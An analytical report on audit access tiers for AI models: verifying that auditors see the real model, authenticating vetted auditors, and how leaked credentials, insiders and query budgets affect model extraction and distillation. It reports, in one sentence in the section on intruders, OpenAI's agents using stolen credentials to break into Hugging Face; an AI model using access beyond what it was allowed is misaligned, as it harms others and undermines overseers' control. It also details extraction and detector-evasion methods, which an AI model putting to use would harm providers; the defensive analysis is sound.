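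Full logits would help narrow down the cause. Finlayson and colleagues point out that if a model's logits change but stay in the same subspace, the last layer is the same, so the company has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the company has probably fine-tuned the whole model. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes a related check. A model's log-probabilities all lie on an ellipse specific to that model, so someone who knows the ellipse can test whether an output came from the model without knowing the prompt. Auditors with full logits could use either method to confirm that their own model stayed the same throughout an audit, but they couldn't use either on a public tier that returns only text.

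Auditors could still use the auditor tier's probabilities to test the public tier's text. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer from the suspect service and about 100 from a trusted reference model, then ranks the suspect answer among them using the reference model's probabilities. If both services run the same model, every rank is equally likely. Only the reference model has to provide probabilities, so the auditor tier could serve as the reference if it can score text that auditors supply. Hidden reasoning would complicate this test too.

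### Asking as an ordinary customer

All these comparisons need answers that the company believes it is giving to a customer, so the auditor also has to open ordinary accounts. In a simulation with census data, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues gave an auditor 750 queries and used 127 of them for cross-checks against the public interface. This gave a 70% chance of detecting a manipulation just large enough to pass the fairness test, even though their method matched records between the two sources correctly only 94.2% of the time. They argue that regulations should guarantee auditors access to public interfaces as well as to dedicated ones.

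Small edits are harder to catch than a whole substitute model. If the company changes m of n answers and the auditor secretly checks k of them against the public tier, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

At the bank's rate of 2 changes in 400, 20 checks would catch a change only 9.5% of the time. If a substitute model changed 5% of the answers, 60 checks would catch at least one change 95% of the time.

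Godinot and colleagues propose a way to force a cheating company to falsify more answers, which makes the auditor's checks more likely to find a false one. The company labels a much larger set of applications and commits to the answers. The auditor then reads only the 400 that count, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up database entries without revealing which ones. Because the company doesn't know which answers count, it has to falsify many more of them to be confident of passing.

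The checks have to stay secret because, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, a platform that knows what the auditor will compare its answers with can always produce answers that look both fair and honest. But auditors who disguise their accounts may look like distillers. If the company follows the US agencies' advice and alters its answers to suspected distillers, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the company had switched models. The audit agreement would need a procedure for ruling this out before anyone publishes an accusation.

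### Committing to one set of weights

*Trust from afar*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, states that no statistical test alone can rule out the provider switching models during an audit. It proposes that the provider publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights and attach to each response a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it. If responses to auditors and to the public carried valid proofs for the same commitment, they would have come from the same weights.

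Proving every public answer is far too slow at present, but a company could prove a random sample afterwards. If another model had produced 5% of the public answers, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them 99.4% of the time. At zkLLM's speed, those proofs would take one machine up to 25 hours. Customers would also need signed copies of their answers. *AuthPrint* points out that a provider can otherwise plausibly deny that a particular model answered a particular query.

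A signed model name is much weaker evidence of which model was served than a commitment to weights. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) checked 187 video files from one vendor, and every signature named the model the researchers had requested. Such a signature proves only what the vendor claimed, because no signature in a file can show which weights or precision the vendor used. Even a commitment to weights does not cover filters or hidden prompts, and the vendor would have to issue a new one for every update and quantised copy.

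### What the public loses when it gets only text

Outsiders who aren't auditors have access only to the public tier. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, another ICML 2026 paper, asked whether such people could tell, without choosing the prompts or planting identifying marks, that an API was serving a descendant of a known model. They evaluated 182 model variants from six families, comparing descendants with difficult non-descendants from the same family. Their score, based on the likelihood of whole sequences, had an AUROC between 0.85 and 1.00. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen descendant above a randomly chosen non-descendant, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

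Of the outputs Kim and Lee tested, the least detailed that allowed this screening was one log-probability per token. Without it the signal disappeared, although comparing text could still work if the prompts were known. Even with log-probabilities, the method couldn't identify which descendant was running, and adversarial system prompts defeated it. Kim and Lee recommend it for "triage", not as proof. Under tiered access, a company could also fine-tune the public model to behave better for auditors, and both versions would pass because they descend from the same model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) attempts the harder task of tracing how models descend from one another, but it assumes that the user can get log-probabilities for any text they choose.

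A company that limits its public tier to text therefore makes it harder for the public to check that auditors saw the real model. If the public tier included one log-probability per token, an auditor could publish a few hundred prompts with the answers and their log-probabilities, and customers could run the same prompts and compare the numbers. The company could prepare for published prompts, so the auditor would have to keep releasing new ones.

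A single log-probability also leaks information about the model, as NightVision showed, but that attack needed around ten billion requests. Comparing tiers might need a few hundred, so a provider could allow comparisons and still notice the attack, even if the attacker spread it over thousands of accounts. The leak is a good reason to withhold full logits and logit bias, but a fairly poor reason to withhold a single log-probability. The log-probability might also help distillers a little, though they already get the text.

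The loss to the public is also smaller than Kim and Lee's result suggests, because some checks work on text alone. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* reports 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall in identifying derived models from their outputs, in tests on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters. The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues uses prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. Five such prompts, sampled three times each, detected small changes almost as well as log-probabilities did. Running this check hourly costs about $2.20 a year.

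The researchers found usable prompts on 73 to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, but they excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which would rule out most of the leading companies' best models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was part of the hidden text. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their newest models' reasoning in the same way, so this cheap substitute for log-probabilities may not work on the models that outside auditors most often examine.

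## How a vetted auditor is authenticated

A correct password is weak evidence that the person using a special login is the vetted auditor. A former employee of the audit organisation might still have the password, and a current one might use it on an infected home computer or for work that nobody approved. The company therefore has to establish which organisation and which person are asking, on which device and for what purpose.

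Suppose a company lets three employees of an evaluation organisation test an unreleased model for six weeks. Its record of the approval might look like this:

| What the company approved | How its server can check |
|---|---|
| One evaluation organisation | The credential belongs to that organisation's account |
| Three named employees | Each signs in with a personal credential |
| Three laptops | Each holds a secret key that nobody can copy off it |
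| Safety tests of one model | The credential works only in a project set up for those tests |
| Raw reasoning and one log-probability per token, but no full logits | A list of permitted output fields |
| No use of logit bias | A list of permitted settings |
| 200,000 queries over six weeks | A counter and an end date |

The check on purpose is the weakest. The server can see which project a query came from, but not why the employee sent it.

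### Proving who the auditor is

Identity proofing connects an account to a real person or organisation, and usually happens once, before the company issues a credential. Authentication happens at each login and shows that the same person has come back. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) grade the two separately, each on a three-level scale, because someone can pass a strict passport check and then protect the account with a weak password. The top level requires an in-person meeting with a trained agent for proofing, and a cryptographic key that cannot leave its device for authentication.

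OpenAI and Anthropic check identities remotely through an outside company, Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an organisation provides its legal name, address, official registration details and, if requested, evidence that the applicant has authority to act for it.

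OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the rest of the process for organisations that want fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Persona emails the contact named on the application and verifies the business. OpenAI then runs its own checks, decides what to approve, and confirms which users, models and projects the approval covers.

Verifying an organisation doesn't establish who will send its queries. The analyst Avivah Litan made this point about OpenAI's organisation check in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, a customer who had failed the check reported that he made his wife an administrator and she verified the organisation with her own ID. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which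 makes it harder for one person to vouch for dozens of accounts. But an auditor tier would need to verify each employee who can see the detailed outputs.

### One request from login to answer

After proofing, a request from one of the three employees could go as follows:

1. The employee signs in with a physical security key, and the company's login service issues an access token that expires in an hour. (An access token is a temporary credential, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model writes.)
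2. The employee's program sends the query, the access token and a list of the extra outputs it wants.
3. The server checks that the access token is genuine and still valid, and that the request comes from an approved laptop and network.
4. The server compares the requested outputs and settings with the approval record.
5. The server runs the model and builds a reply that contains only the permitted fields.
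6. The server logs the employee, device, model version, fields returned and length of the reply.

If the program asked for full logits as well, the server could silently omit them or reject the request. A rejection is better for the auditor, who might otherwise mistake the missing field for a software fault. OpenAI already rejects some requests for extra detail. A user in the forum thread *How to extract GPT-5 reasoning summaries with @langchain/openai?* requested a summary of GPT-5's reasoning and got an error message stating that the organisation "must be verified to generate reasoning summaries".

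The company also has to decide what level of access a request gets if it doesn't specify one. OpenAI used to apply the customer's highest level by default in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, a request gets standard treatment unless it names the programme. The same rule would suit an auditor tier, because it would keep log-probabilities and raw reasoning from routine queries off the auditor's disk.

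A log like the one in step 6 is enough to enforce a query budget and to find out later who received a particular kind of output, and it doesn't need to contain the auditor's test questions. Companies that monitor how customers use a model keep more than this. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires data retention from nearly all participants so the company can look for misuse. An auditor who wants to keep the test questions secret might refuse such terms.

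Access should end when the work does, or when an employee leaves. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Authentication*, personal keys stop working when their owner loses access to the organisation. An older type, the workspace key, belongs to no one and keeps working after its creator leaves, until it expires or someone disables it. Withdrawal can also be delayed, as OpenAI warns that changes to a project's Daybreak access may not take effect for up to 15 minutes. At ten requests a second, someone with a stolen key could collect another 9,000 replies in that time.

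### Why holding a key proves so little

An ordinary API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with every request. It is a bearer token, which *OAuth 2.0 Bearer Token Usage* (2012) defines as a token that anyone who has it can use. If an auditor pastes a key into a shared notebook or accidentally publishes it with some code, the server can't distinguish the auditor's requests from a stranger's. Several measures reduce this risk, but each leaves a different gap.

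**Short-lived tokens** limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. Anthropic offers them through Workload Identity Federation. The customer's own identity provider, such as Okta or a cloud service, signs a statement of which program is running. Anthropic checks the signature, matches the statement against rules the customer has set, and issues a temporary access token. According to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), Anthropic records every exchange against a named service account. The customer has no permanent Anthropic key to lose, but Anthropic's developer guide warns that a permanent secret earlier in the chain, such as a cloud password that can produce the signed statements, would still undermine the arrangement.

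Someone who made ten requests a second could get about 6 million replies from a key that lasted seven days, but only 36,000 from a token that lasted an hour. The shorter lifetime would make distillation much harder, but it would do little to hide a model's width if the replies included full logits, since one long reply might be enough to reveal it.

**Hardware keys** protect the login. The device holds a private key that never leaves it, and at each login it signs a fresh challenge together with the website's address, so a signature obtained by a fake site doesn't work on the real one. OpenAI requires individual members of Daybreak to have at least one physical key, and doesn't accept a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager. When a member registers the key, OpenAI also checks signed information from the device about its model. The key protects only the login, so if the service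 then issues an ordinary bearer token, a thief can steal that instead.

**Mutual certificates** protect the auditor's requests. On a normal web connection, only the server proves its identity. With mutual TLS, the auditor's computer also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. RFC 8705, an OAuth standard from 2020, describes how to put a fingerprint of that certificate in the access token. The server compares the fingerprint with the certificate on the connection, so a copied token fails on any computer without the private key.

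A newer OAuth standard, *Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (2023), gets a similar result without certificates. The program signs a short statement for each request, containing the request's address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the access token. The server checks the signature against the key it originally tied the token to. It can also reject any statement it has already received, so a thief who copies one can't send it again.

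With **network restrictions**, the provider accepts requests only from listed internet addresses. OpenAI requires this by default for API access to GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialised models. The restriction prevents a stranger who finds an API key online from using it, but doesn't stop a colleague in the same office. An auditor who travels would have to connect through the organisation's network.

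The published systems use only some of these protections. Anthropic's guide describes the temporary credential from Workload Identity Federation as a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires, unless a network restriction blocks them. Under OpenAI's instructions for Daybreak, API customers still use a project's API key. Mutual certificates or signed requests would be worth adopting for an auditor tier that returned logits, since a thief needs so few replies. Even these would not help if malware took over the auditor's laptop, because the malware's requests would come from the right device with the right key.

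### Programmes that already check identity

The large trusted-access programmes are the best public examples of this machinery in use. The table gives their main terms in late 2026.

| Programme | What applicants provide | What approval changes | Login rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Business records, a government ID or both | Access to certain models and features | Ordinary login |
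| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Identity or business check; planned defensive work | Fewer refusals on some general models | Physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Separate approval with stronger checks; organisations only | Specialised models and fewer refusals | Single company login; listed network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Identity or business check; description of security work | Fewer blocks on defensive work | API keys limited to seven days, and banned from 15 December 2026 |
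| Anthropic Red Team Access | Evidence of professional testing; organisations only | Fewer blocks on authorised attacks | No API keys; company-controlled devices; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authority to test critical systems; review with the US government | Fewer blocks on the most dangerous techniques | As for Red Team Access, plus malware protection; up to 25 users |

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm can point to a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

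Anthropic can enforce some of its rules directly. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number falls. Administrators count towards the limit. For other requirements, such as background checks, the organisation only has to attest that it complies.

OpenAI has similar arrangements for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations about themselves and their proposed work before OpenAI gives them access to its general models for that work. GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, has a separate application, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits it to approved users within eligible organisations.

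Almost all of these programmes control what a model will do, not how much detail its answers contain. Daybreak changes what models refuse and which models are available. Anthropic's programme changes only its cybersecurity safeguards, so a tester with the highest approval still gets at most a summary of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer and classify it as "reasoning extraction".

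The exception is OpenAI's organisation verification. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* states that customers may need to complete it before they can get summaries of the latest models' reasoning. A customer's post in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* suggests that when OpenAI introduced the rule for o3 and o4-mini in 2025, customers in the two highest usage tiers could use the models without verification but did not receive the reasoning summaries. Two customers could therefore query the same model and get different levels of detail depending on whether they had shown an ID.

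OpenAI's rule is a small example of an output tier, though verification unlocks only a summary and not the raw reasoning that METR and Transluce get under individual agreements. It shows that a provider can tie a single output field to an identity check on a service with a very large number of customers. Extending the check to log-probabilities or raw reasoning would be more a change of policy than a new technical problem.

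### What a valid login leaves open

Authentication can show that an approved employee sent a query from an approved laptop, but not what the employee intends to do with the answer. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it also relies on other safeguards.

Monitoring helps more with cybersecurity than it would with detailed outputs. A request to attack a hospital's network looks different from a request to fix it, but queries for log-probabilities may look the same whether the auditor plans to test a model's calibration or estimate its width. Restricting the fields and settings at the lookup stage is therefore more reliable than trying to detect bad intent afterwards.

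Authentication also can't control what happens to an answer after delivery, so companies try to control this by contract. OpenAI's terms for companies in its cybersecurity programme make the customer responsible for everything done with its approved credentials, forbid sharing them with third parties, and require the customer to report suspected misuse immediately. If a breach harms somebody else, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on liability. OpenAI can also suspend or end access without a refund.

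Anthropic requires a security firm to get separate approval before using its special access for clients. Under the managed-service option, the firm's staff run the model and give clients only finished work that they have reviewed, never the raw output. A similar rule could let an audit organisation publish its conclusions while keeping the model's log-probabilities and reasoning to itself, though Anthropic would still depend on the organisation to follow it.

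### Who the checks keep out

Identity checks are easier for a company with a legal department than for a researcher working alone. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access, but not for the higher levels. A physical security key is a modest expense. A larger problem is that some researchers don't belong to an eligible organisation, or live in a country the programme doesn't serve. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and GPT-Rosalind was initially open only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI now also accepts applications from academic laboratories, but only at American universities. Location might also matter because somebody could compel an organisation to hand over its access, according to an October 2026 version of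 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

Genuine documents can also fail the check. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer working alone reported that a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese did not match an OpenAI account in English. The system then blocked the developer from trying again with a passport. Individual complaints like this don't show how often the checks fail, but they do show how a failure can affect someone with no account manager to call. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologized and asked them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval.

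Some people object to handing over the documents. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports users' fears that Anthropic would store their data or use it for other purposes. Anthropic replies that Persona holds the images, and that Anthropic neither copies them to its own systems nor trains models on them. Anthropic also allows several attempts at verification and offers a form for people who still can't pass.

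OpenAI is less flexible about failed checks. It says that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it won't give details of a decision. OpenAI does concede part of the wider objection in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, where it acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. It defends the safeguards as a conservative approach to research that could also cause harm. The program offers special access to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, which doesn't help an independent researcher.

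NIST's guidelines describe a trusted referee for people who cannot pass the standard identity check. The referee is trained to judge unusual cases and decide whether other evidence of identity is good enough. An auditor tier would have far fewer applicants than a public API, so a company could have a person review each failed check.

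## Whether leaked credentials and insiders reopen extraction

If a company sends log-probabilities and raw reasoning only to vetted auditors, someone trying to copy the model could still get them by stealing an auditor's login, bribing an employee, or breaking into the computer where the auditor saved the replies. Whether giving the public less detailed outputs still protects the model then depends on how much data the copier needs and how much they can collect before someone notices.

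### Five ways out

| Route | What the copier gets | What cancelling the auditor's login does |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Replies to any prompt the copier chooses, at the auditor's level of detail | Stops new replies |
| Dishonest or careless auditor | Saved outputs, and whatever the auditor has learned | Stops new replies |
| Theft of the auditor's saved results | Replies to the auditor's own test questions | Nothing |
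| A contractor's system | Whatever the contractor holds, which may include working logins | Helps only if the contractor's own logins stop working too |
| The company's own staff | Possibly the outputs of every tier, and internal documents | Nothing |

Revoking a credential can't recover outputs that have already been sent. Revocation is most useful when a credential has been stolen, because the thief may have had little time to use it. The expiring accounts that Charnock and colleagues recommend in their January paper also end the thief's access, even if nobody notices the theft.

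Someone who steals a saved file can't choose the prompts, but for some kinds of extraction this hardly matters. Suppose the bank's loan model is a logistic regression with 100 features, and its auditor saved 400 applications with the exact probability for each. If the applications are varied enough, a thief could solve for all 101 parameters without querying the model. A thief could probably find a language model's width from saved outputs too, since Carlini and colleagues found it with random prompts and an auditor's test questions would probably work just as well. A stolen file is less useful for distillation than a live login. A file of answers about dangerous biology is poor material for training a general-purpose competitor, while a thief with a login could ask about whatever the competitor's model does badly.

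An auditor can also leak information without losing any file. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge between them. A confidentiality agreement discourages this but can't erase what an evaluator remembers.

Deleting the outputs when the audit ends leaves less to steal. Carlini and colleagues deleted all the data from their attack after confirming the results with OpenAI. But a company has to trust that the auditor deleted the outputs, and no one can reanalyse them later. Marking each auditor's outputs might help the company trace a leak but would not reverse it.

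Some stolen information loses value over time. A model's width or last layer reveals little about a successor with a different architecture. But a competitor keeps any abilities it has already trained into its own model.

### A contractor's login and Claude Mythos Preview

The closest public case to a leak from an auditor tier involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. In April 2026 Anthropic offered the model to eight named technology and finance companies and about 40 other organisations to secure their own software. About two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced the offer.

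The group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model reportedly used the login of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group also used details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup, to work out where to find the model. Fortune (2026) describes the forum as a private Discord chat.

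The evidence is decent but incomplete. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents, along with screenshots and a live demonstration. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and said it had not detected any breach beyond them. This statement does not confirm the details about the contractor's login.

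If those details are right, the login belonged to someone with a legitimate reason to have one, so checking that person's passport would not have prevented the misuse. Tying the login to one company laptop would have made it harder for the rest of the group to join in, although its owner could still have typed the others' prompts for them. Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Restricting the login to the one model and project its owner was testing would have prevented that.

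The group reportedly stayed away from offensive hacking tasks to avoid attracting attention. Someone copying a model can do it entirely with ordinary questions, so watching the content of queries may not catch them. The case is good evidence that an evaluator's login can reach unauthorized people within hours, but it isn't evidence of extraction, because SiliconANGLE describes no attempt to copy the model and doesn't mention log-probabilities or raw reasoning.

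### Intruders and employees

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, describes this as a test under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders look for flaws and report them. The agents got in through sales, human resources and IT software made by other companies. Cathedral says they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they never reached customer conversations, Claude's responses, source code or weights.

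There is no sign that any auditor's outputs leaked. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the implications for national security and did not disclose all of its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Cathedral's report was still a draft when the news broke, and nobody had named the software vendors or the flaws.

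Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, then gave up and turned to the business tools (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). If so, the systems that serve the model were harder to enter than the ones around them. An intruder who finds a model's width in a Slack message doesn't need logits to work it out. Audit organisations presumably use similar business software, and a small nonprofit probably has fewer people guarding it than Anthropic does.

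Logins stolen from one organisation can also open another's systems. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Access can be bought, too. The September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI describes a grey market of proxies, called "transfer stations", that Chinese companies use to get around American companies' geographic restrictions. It also describes bulk purchases of premium subscriptions for teams of developers to share. An auditor's login would probably sell for far more than the accounts in this trade, because it gives access to text that no ordinary account can get.

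Employees are a harder problem because many of them need access that no outsider has. Tangermann mentions the October arrest of a man accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI, a kind of spying that login restrictions would not prevent.

A more relevant dispute had begun at OpenAI a few days earlier. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and initially said they had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Washenko's *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (2026) reports an allegation that they had shared information with an external AI safety group. The researchers reject OpenAI's account of why it dismissed them.

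Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. ABC News reported that, as of 9 October, OpenAI had not been more specific about what the three did.

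Outsiders don't know what the researchers shared, so they can't tell whether this was a leak, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it helped anyone copy a model. The case does show that a company and its staff can disagree about what an invited evaluator may hear, which could damage audits. METR has had to rely on OpenAI's assurances about how it trained its models, and the dismissed researchers fear that the affair has discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. A written list of what employees may tell each evaluator would protect the company's secrets better than dismissing people afterward, and would make it safer for employees to answer questions.

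### What a query budget can stop

A query budget limits how much someone with a stolen login or a dishonest auditor can collect, but it protects the model only if an audit needs fewer queries than copying does. The table compares the two under the hypothetical approval, which gives an evaluation organisation 200,000 queries over six weeks. The times assume ten queries a second and, for the width, one list of logits per reply.

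| Task | Queries | Time | Would a budget of 200,000 stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a small yes-or-no logistic regression from its probabilities | 41 on average | 4 seconds | No |
| Find a width of 4,096 from full logits | Slightly more than 4,096 | 7 minutes | No |
| Run a 10,000-question benchmark honestly | 10,000 | 17 minutes | No |
| DeepSeek's reported distillation of Claude | More than 150,000 | 4 hours | No |
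| Moonshot's | More than 3.4 million | 4 days | Yes |
| MiniMax's | More than 13 million | 15 days | Yes |
| Alibaba's, May to July 2026 | More than 151 million | Nearly 6 months | Yes |
| Estimate a width with NightVision | Around 10 billion | 32 years | Yes |

An auditor running a benchmark honestly collects more than twice as many lists of logits as the attack on the model's width requires, so the width can be worked out from the ordinary results. The same lists would also reveal the model's last layer, apart from the ambiguity that Carlini and colleagues could not remove.

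A budget of 4,000 full lists would keep a width of 4,096 hidden, but it would rule out the benchmark. The budget would also have to count lists rather than queries, since one long reply can contain thousands of lists. Smaller tests reveal less because the rank of the lists can't exceed their number. A 400-question test with one list per question shows only that the width is at least 400, but eleven different tests of that size would be enough to reveal the full width.

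Limiting how many tokens the server scores is a much better defence. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker doesn't need the logits for the whole vocabulary, only for more tokens than the model is wide. The rank is therefore at most the smallest of these numbers:

- the number of lists
- the number of tokens the server scores in each list
- the model's width

If the 10,000 benchmark questions are multiple choice, the server can return scores for only A, B, C and D. The matrix of scores then has a rank of at most four, so its rank reveals nothing useful about the model's width, however many questions the auditor asks. The auditor loses almost nothing, because the test needs only those four scores.

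A thief could try to get around this by repeating each prompt and asking for different tokens each time. The server would then have to limit how many different tokens one user can score for the same prompt. Carlini and colleagues considered such a limit for public services that allow logit bias. If each query reveals five scores, a limit of about 819 queries per prompt would keep the total below 4,096. They noted that a company that calculated the limit from the true width would reveal the width to anyone who discovered the limit, so it would have to choose the number some other way. They also noted that the server would have to remember every user's queries and combine them across accounts, which is bad for privacy. Both problems are milder in an auditor tier, where a limit of 100 tokens would suit most tests and the server would track only a few users. The server could store a short fingerprint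 of each prompt instead of the auditor's secret questions.

The size of the budget matters more for distillation. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks down the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026. DeepSeek's campaign was only about 1% of the total and would have fitted inside the invented auditor's budget with 50,000 queries to spare. With a budget of 20,000 queries, an auditor could still run the benchmark twice, but a thief could collect at most 13% of what DeepSeek did.

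That comparison is rough because Anthropic's figures don't show how much DeepSeek gained from its 150,000 exchanges, and because a thief in the auditor tier would get Claude's unedited reasoning instead of having to prompt Claude to reconstruct it. Each reply might then be more useful for training, so 20,000 might be enough to improve a competitor's model. A small budget makes distillation harder and probably narrower, but doesn't rule it out.

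Richer outputs can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. If a company refused to score an answer that its model gives once in 10,000 replies, and instead let the auditor draw a million samples, it would hand over more than six times as many replies as DeepSeek collected. Charnock and colleagues warn that commercial rate limits may already be too tight for statistically significant results. Scoring the answers that auditors supply would ease that problem.

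### What monitoring adds

Monitoring can't detect the extraction of a model's width from a full-logit benchmark, because the queries are the same as an honest auditor's. It has a better chance of catching a stolen login, because the company knows which people and laptops it approved and roughly what they planned to test. If an evaluator studying biological risks suddenly requests thousands of programming tasks at night from a new network, someone at the company should call the evaluator. A patient thief who added only 1,000 queries a day would be harder to notice, since the invented organisation's 200,000 queries already average about 4,800 a day. At that rate, the thief would pass 4,096 logit lists on the fifth day but have at most 42,000 replies after six weeks. Monitoring is therefore more useful against distillation than against the theft of small secrets such as the model's width.

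A simple safeguard would be to send the auditor a weekly record of its own queries and ask it to confirm that its staff sent them. Slow theft would show up as queries nobody recognised. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected and what they did. This check depends on the auditor answering honestly, so it wouldn't catch an employee who was in charge of the records.

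Carlini and colleagues mention automated detectors by Juuti and colleagues (2019) and Pal and colleagues (2021) that look for suspicious patterns in queries. Citing Feng and colleagues (2023), they say such defences are often vulnerable to attack, and they conclude that a robust one would have to improve on the state of the art. They don't give detection or evasion rates. Anthropic's October estimate of a 90 to 99% cut in the data distillers obtained is more encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many distillers Anthropic caught.

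Detection can also come late. OpenAI says the earliest activity it observed in the campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning was in the first week of July 2026. It announced on 30 September that it had disrupted the campaign, though it may have acted earlier. Even a same-day response, which Anthropic says it made to Cathedral, would be too slow to keep a model's width secret, though it could stop a large distillation campaign near its beginning.

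An imperfect detector is much more useful when a service has few users. Suppose a detector catches 95% of copiers each month and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. On a public service with a million accounts, of which 3,500 belong to copiers, it would flag 3,325 copiers and 9,965 honest users, so three-quarters of the alarms would be false. In an auditor tier with 30 honest users, the same detector would raise a false alarm about once every three months, and an employee could investigate it with a phone call.

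### A few auditors against an open interface

Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak proprietary information, and argue that companies can probably manage the risk with measures other industries already use. These include limiting each evaluator's access to what the work requires, dividing duties between people, and banning wireless connections on outside devices. Their argument is strongest for distillation, because large distillation campaigns depend on many accounts.

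The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, too few for a quota on ordinary customers to stop. The distillers could spread their requests this way because they could easily open more accounts, and the joint advisory describes systems that switch automatically to another route when a company blocks one. Nobody could get 24,000 fake auditors through a check in which staff confirm each person's employer and approve each laptop. If a company blocked a distiller's auditor login, the distiller also couldn't get the same outputs through a cloud reseller that doesn't offer the auditor tier.

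Suppose a company approves ten audit organisations and allows each 200,000 queries. If thieves took over all ten accounts and used every query, they would get 2 million replies, about 1.3% of the number in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. Even if each reply were several times as useful as a public one, the public interface would still be the larger risk.

The argument is weaker for secrets that can escape in a single leak. If each of the ten organisations had a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one would be

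1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Each additional auditor who receives full logits makes it more likely that the model's width will leak. This risk may be acceptable for a language model, since the width is of little immediate use to someone trying to copy it, but not for the bank, because a leaked file of outputs could reveal its entire model. The bank would do better to run the auditor's tests in an enclave and release only the results.

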